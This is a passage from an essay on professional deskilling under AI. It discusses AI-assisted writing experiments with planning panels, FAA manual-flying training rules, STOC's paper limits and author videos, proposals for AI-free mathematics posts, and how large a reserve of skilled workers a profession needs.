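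Refusing to use AI could also slow research down. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Lazić signed, warns that the use of AI may "become incentivized for its own sake". Bachman writes in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Bachman objects that they may have to give up results altogether, because machines might find proofs that no human can understand.

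Programmers would find it harder than mathematicians to agree on limits. Mathematicians largely judge one another's work, whereas a software company sells to customers who mostly do not care how it wrote the code.

### Who chooses which skills to give up

Some skills are not worth keeping. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, defines "unlearning" as deskilling by choice, when the skill no longer has any value to you. Someone who gives up long division because they own a calculator may have unlearned it in this sense. In Belshaw's reading, Braverman objected to managers making this choice for their workers, not to the loss of a skill in itself.

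The definition is hard to apply because people often can't tell whether they still need a skill. Belshaw notes that a pilot's ability to fly by hand stays hidden until it is needed. The Finnish accountants did not know what they were giving up. People also don't always give up a skill freely. A programmer whose manager counts finished tasks may stop coding by hand even though no one ordered it.

### Tools that keep the user working

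People get little practice from work they hand over entirely, but a tool's designers can leave part of the work to the user. The tutor in the Turkish school did this by giving hints, and it did not lower students' scores on the later exam.

Another approach is to make people plan before the AI writes anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on 297 American workers, who each wrote a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and advice to a client on hybrid work, both with help from GPT-5.3.

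About half the workers, chosen at random, had two planning panels to fill in before the AI drafted their first document. The first panel had questions about the reader, the message and the document's purpose. The second offered choices about how to analyse the problem, how to structure the document and which difficulties to address. The other workers had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Nobody had the panels for the second document.

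An AI judge rated the work of people who had the panels 0.29 standard deviations higher than the other group's on the first document and 0.21 higher on the second. Human raters, who scored a fifth of the documents, saw a larger benefit. The first document took 28 minutes with the panels and 16 without, while the second took about 11 minutes in both groups. People who had used the panels also gave the AI clearer goals and instructions on the second document, though 37% of them still pasted in the wording of the assignment, compared with 44% of the other group.

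Three days later, the researchers asked participants what each document had been about. Among those who had used the panels, 65% could name the topic of the first document, compared with 46% of those who had used the ordinary chat window. Only 159 people replied, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The poor recall in the chat window group is perhaps more striking than the difference between the groups.

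Everyone in the experiment had the AI for both documents, so the improvement on the second does not show whether anyone wrote better without it. The panels seem to have taught people to brief an AI, a useful skill but a different one from writing. Users also rated the AI as less helpful when it came with the panels, and found the work more demanding. A company selling such a tool might therefore lose customers to a competitor whose tool answered immediately, even if the planning did people good.

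Kewenig and colleagues also review experiments that included a later test without AI. In one, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model gained nothing at first but improved most on the later test. In another, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed good examples written by AI. They put in less effort, but later wrote better letters alone than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. This suggests that less effort does not always mean less learning, at least when people have a good example to study and then have to write their own.

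A system could also hand some tasks back to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding who should do each task, in which people can delegate to AI systems and AI systems to people. The decision would depend partly on how harmful a mistake could be, whether it would be reversible and how easy the result would be to check. A system could use the same criteria to choose practice tasks. For example, an agent might give a programmer a minor bug whose fix is easy to test and reverse, and keep an urgent one that could destroy customers' data.

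This framework is a proposal and not evidence that handing tasks back preserves skill. The safest practice tasks may also be the least like an emergency. Unpredictable handovers might cause lapses like those that may have affected the Polish doctors, so the system would have to make clear when the person was working alone. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that software already assigns work to people in ride-hailing and logistics, and that researchers have linked it to stress and worse jobs.

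### How aviation pays for practice

Some employers do pay their staff to practise work that machines normally do, as airlines do with their pilots. Pilots regularly return to a simulator for training and checks. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, requires airlines to train pilots in manual handling and in recovery from stalls and upsets, in which an aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside normal flight. The FAA's required exercises now include flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, a task that nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment did badly.

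The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, including, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival. It says the captain should decide when, based on the weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience. The FAA warns against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This caution is reasonable, because the studies of pilots do not show how many hours are enough.

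Pilots can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights at little extra cost, because the airline is already paying for the crew and the aircraft, and the plane arrives at about the same time. A programmer could also practise by repairing an occasional real fault by hand, but the repair would take longer than if the agent did it.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), later advice that airlines do not have to follow, recommends that every pilot be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" and that airlines identify suitable opportunities to practise.

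The evidence that these measures work is thin. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the FAA announced plans to survey airlines on how they had responded to its 2017 advice. Such a survey could show whether airlines had changed their policies, but not whether their pilots flew better. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that 30% of 23 airlines said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. The word "crisis" overstates that result, because those pilots may still fly well.

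Simulator sessions may also preserve only the responses pilots rehearse, without preparing them for unfamiliar problems. That could explain why practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study.

Aviation is better evidence about who will pay for training to maintain skills than about how well that training works. When a rule requires every airline to provide the training, no airline can undercut the others by dropping it. Governments impose such rules partly because passengers could die and have no say in how airlines train their pilots. They have less reason to require similar training for programmers who maintain payroll software.

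### Rules that make researchers explain their work

Researchers have begun to make their own rules. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about a flood of submissions and about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

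For STOC 2027, each author may appear on at most five papers, and each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI, but a human author must give the talk and be visible on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

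These rules encourage understanding, which is a different skill from finding a proof. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. An author could let it find the proof, spend two weeks learning how the proof works and then give an excellent talk. The author's understanding would still be valuable, because it would help them check the proof and build on it. But an author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and reviewers cannot ask questions because the talk is recorded.

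STOC describes the rules as experiments. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time but received 1,665. The limit and the video did not prevent a large increase, though there might have been more papers without them.

Hiring committees can ask candidates questions directly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends two guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the research at a board.

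The limit of three papers reduces the pressure to delegate. Suppose one candidate writes two papers a year by hand and another writes ten a year with AI. After 18 months the first has three papers and the second has 15, but each can submit only three. The second candidate still has an advantage, though a smaller one, because they can pick their best three of 15.

Testing understanding also gives candidates a practical reason to acquire it, since they may not get the job otherwise. But a committee has to make the effort to test it. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each applicant for a single paper, and he is not sure someone always read it. He suggests an AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about this. It is too early to tell whether the guidelines and the conference rules preserve any skill.

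### Departments without AI

Weinreich wants mathematicians to keep practicing the whole craft. He argues that people come to understand an argument fully by writing it up themselves, and that reading or explaining an AI's proof is no substitute. He compares a mathematician who passes on an AI's work to a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice will win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but nobody would credit the novice with the win.

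Weinreich proposes that departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, give AI-free papers more weight in promotion and adopt anti-AI policies for students' work. If AI use becomes mainstream anyway, he suggests that journals recognise understanding instead of authorship. Anyone who showed that they fully understood a paper, even after publication, could become one of its "co-owners". He acknowledges that checking this would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course.

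Barak mainly objects that people who need mathematics for practical purposes can't ignore what AI discovers. In Windows on Theory, he also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI. Banning such citations would cut authors off from a growing part of mathematics, while allowing them would leave part of the argument dependent on AI. Barak expects people to keep up with AI's discoveries through better abstractions, even if they don't follow every step of a proof, just as nobody now checks a computer's multiplication by hand.

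This objection is strong against Weinreich's preference, which is for a whole field to reject AI, but much weaker against reserving a few posts for people who work without it. If three members of a 30-person department worked without AI, engineers could still get results from the other 27. Weinreich himself writes that departments could help human mathematicians "at least persist as a minority".

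A university would still need a reason to pay for the reserved posts. The three people in them might teach students to work without AI, or check important results independently. The university would also have to trust them not to use AI, because a chalk talk can show whether someone understands a proof but not whether they found it themselves.

### Losing some skill, a given skill or every expert

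People who call deskilling inevitable may mean any of three things:

- Professionals will lose some skill.
- Professionals must lose a given skill, such as writing code by hand.
- A profession cannot keep even a small reserve of people who have the skill.

Professionals will almost certainly lose some skill. The four premises only have to hold in some cases for this to happen, as they did for the Finnish accountants.

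Showing that professionals must lose a given skill requires ruling out exceptions for that skill. Automation has been able to fly airliners for decades, yet airlines still train pilots to fly by hand, and the pilots in the simulator could do so. Whether programmers keep the ability to write code depends both on what the agent can do and on whether anyone requires them to practise.

The claim that a profession cannot keep any reserve of skilled people is the hardest to defend, because a single employer, university or government could disprove it by paying a few people to practise. But a reserve also needs new recruits. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medallist, stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. If other supervisors did the same, the reserve would eventually disappear as its members retired.

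The number of skilled people needed in reserve depends on whether failures happen one at a time. Suppose 200 companies use the same coding agent, and each needs five skilled programmers to get through a failure. A shared team of a few dozen could handle failures spread over the year, but if the agent stopped working for everyone on the same day, the companies would need 1,000 programmers at once. Aircraft cannot share a reserve because nobody can board mid-flight to help, so every crew needs the skill.
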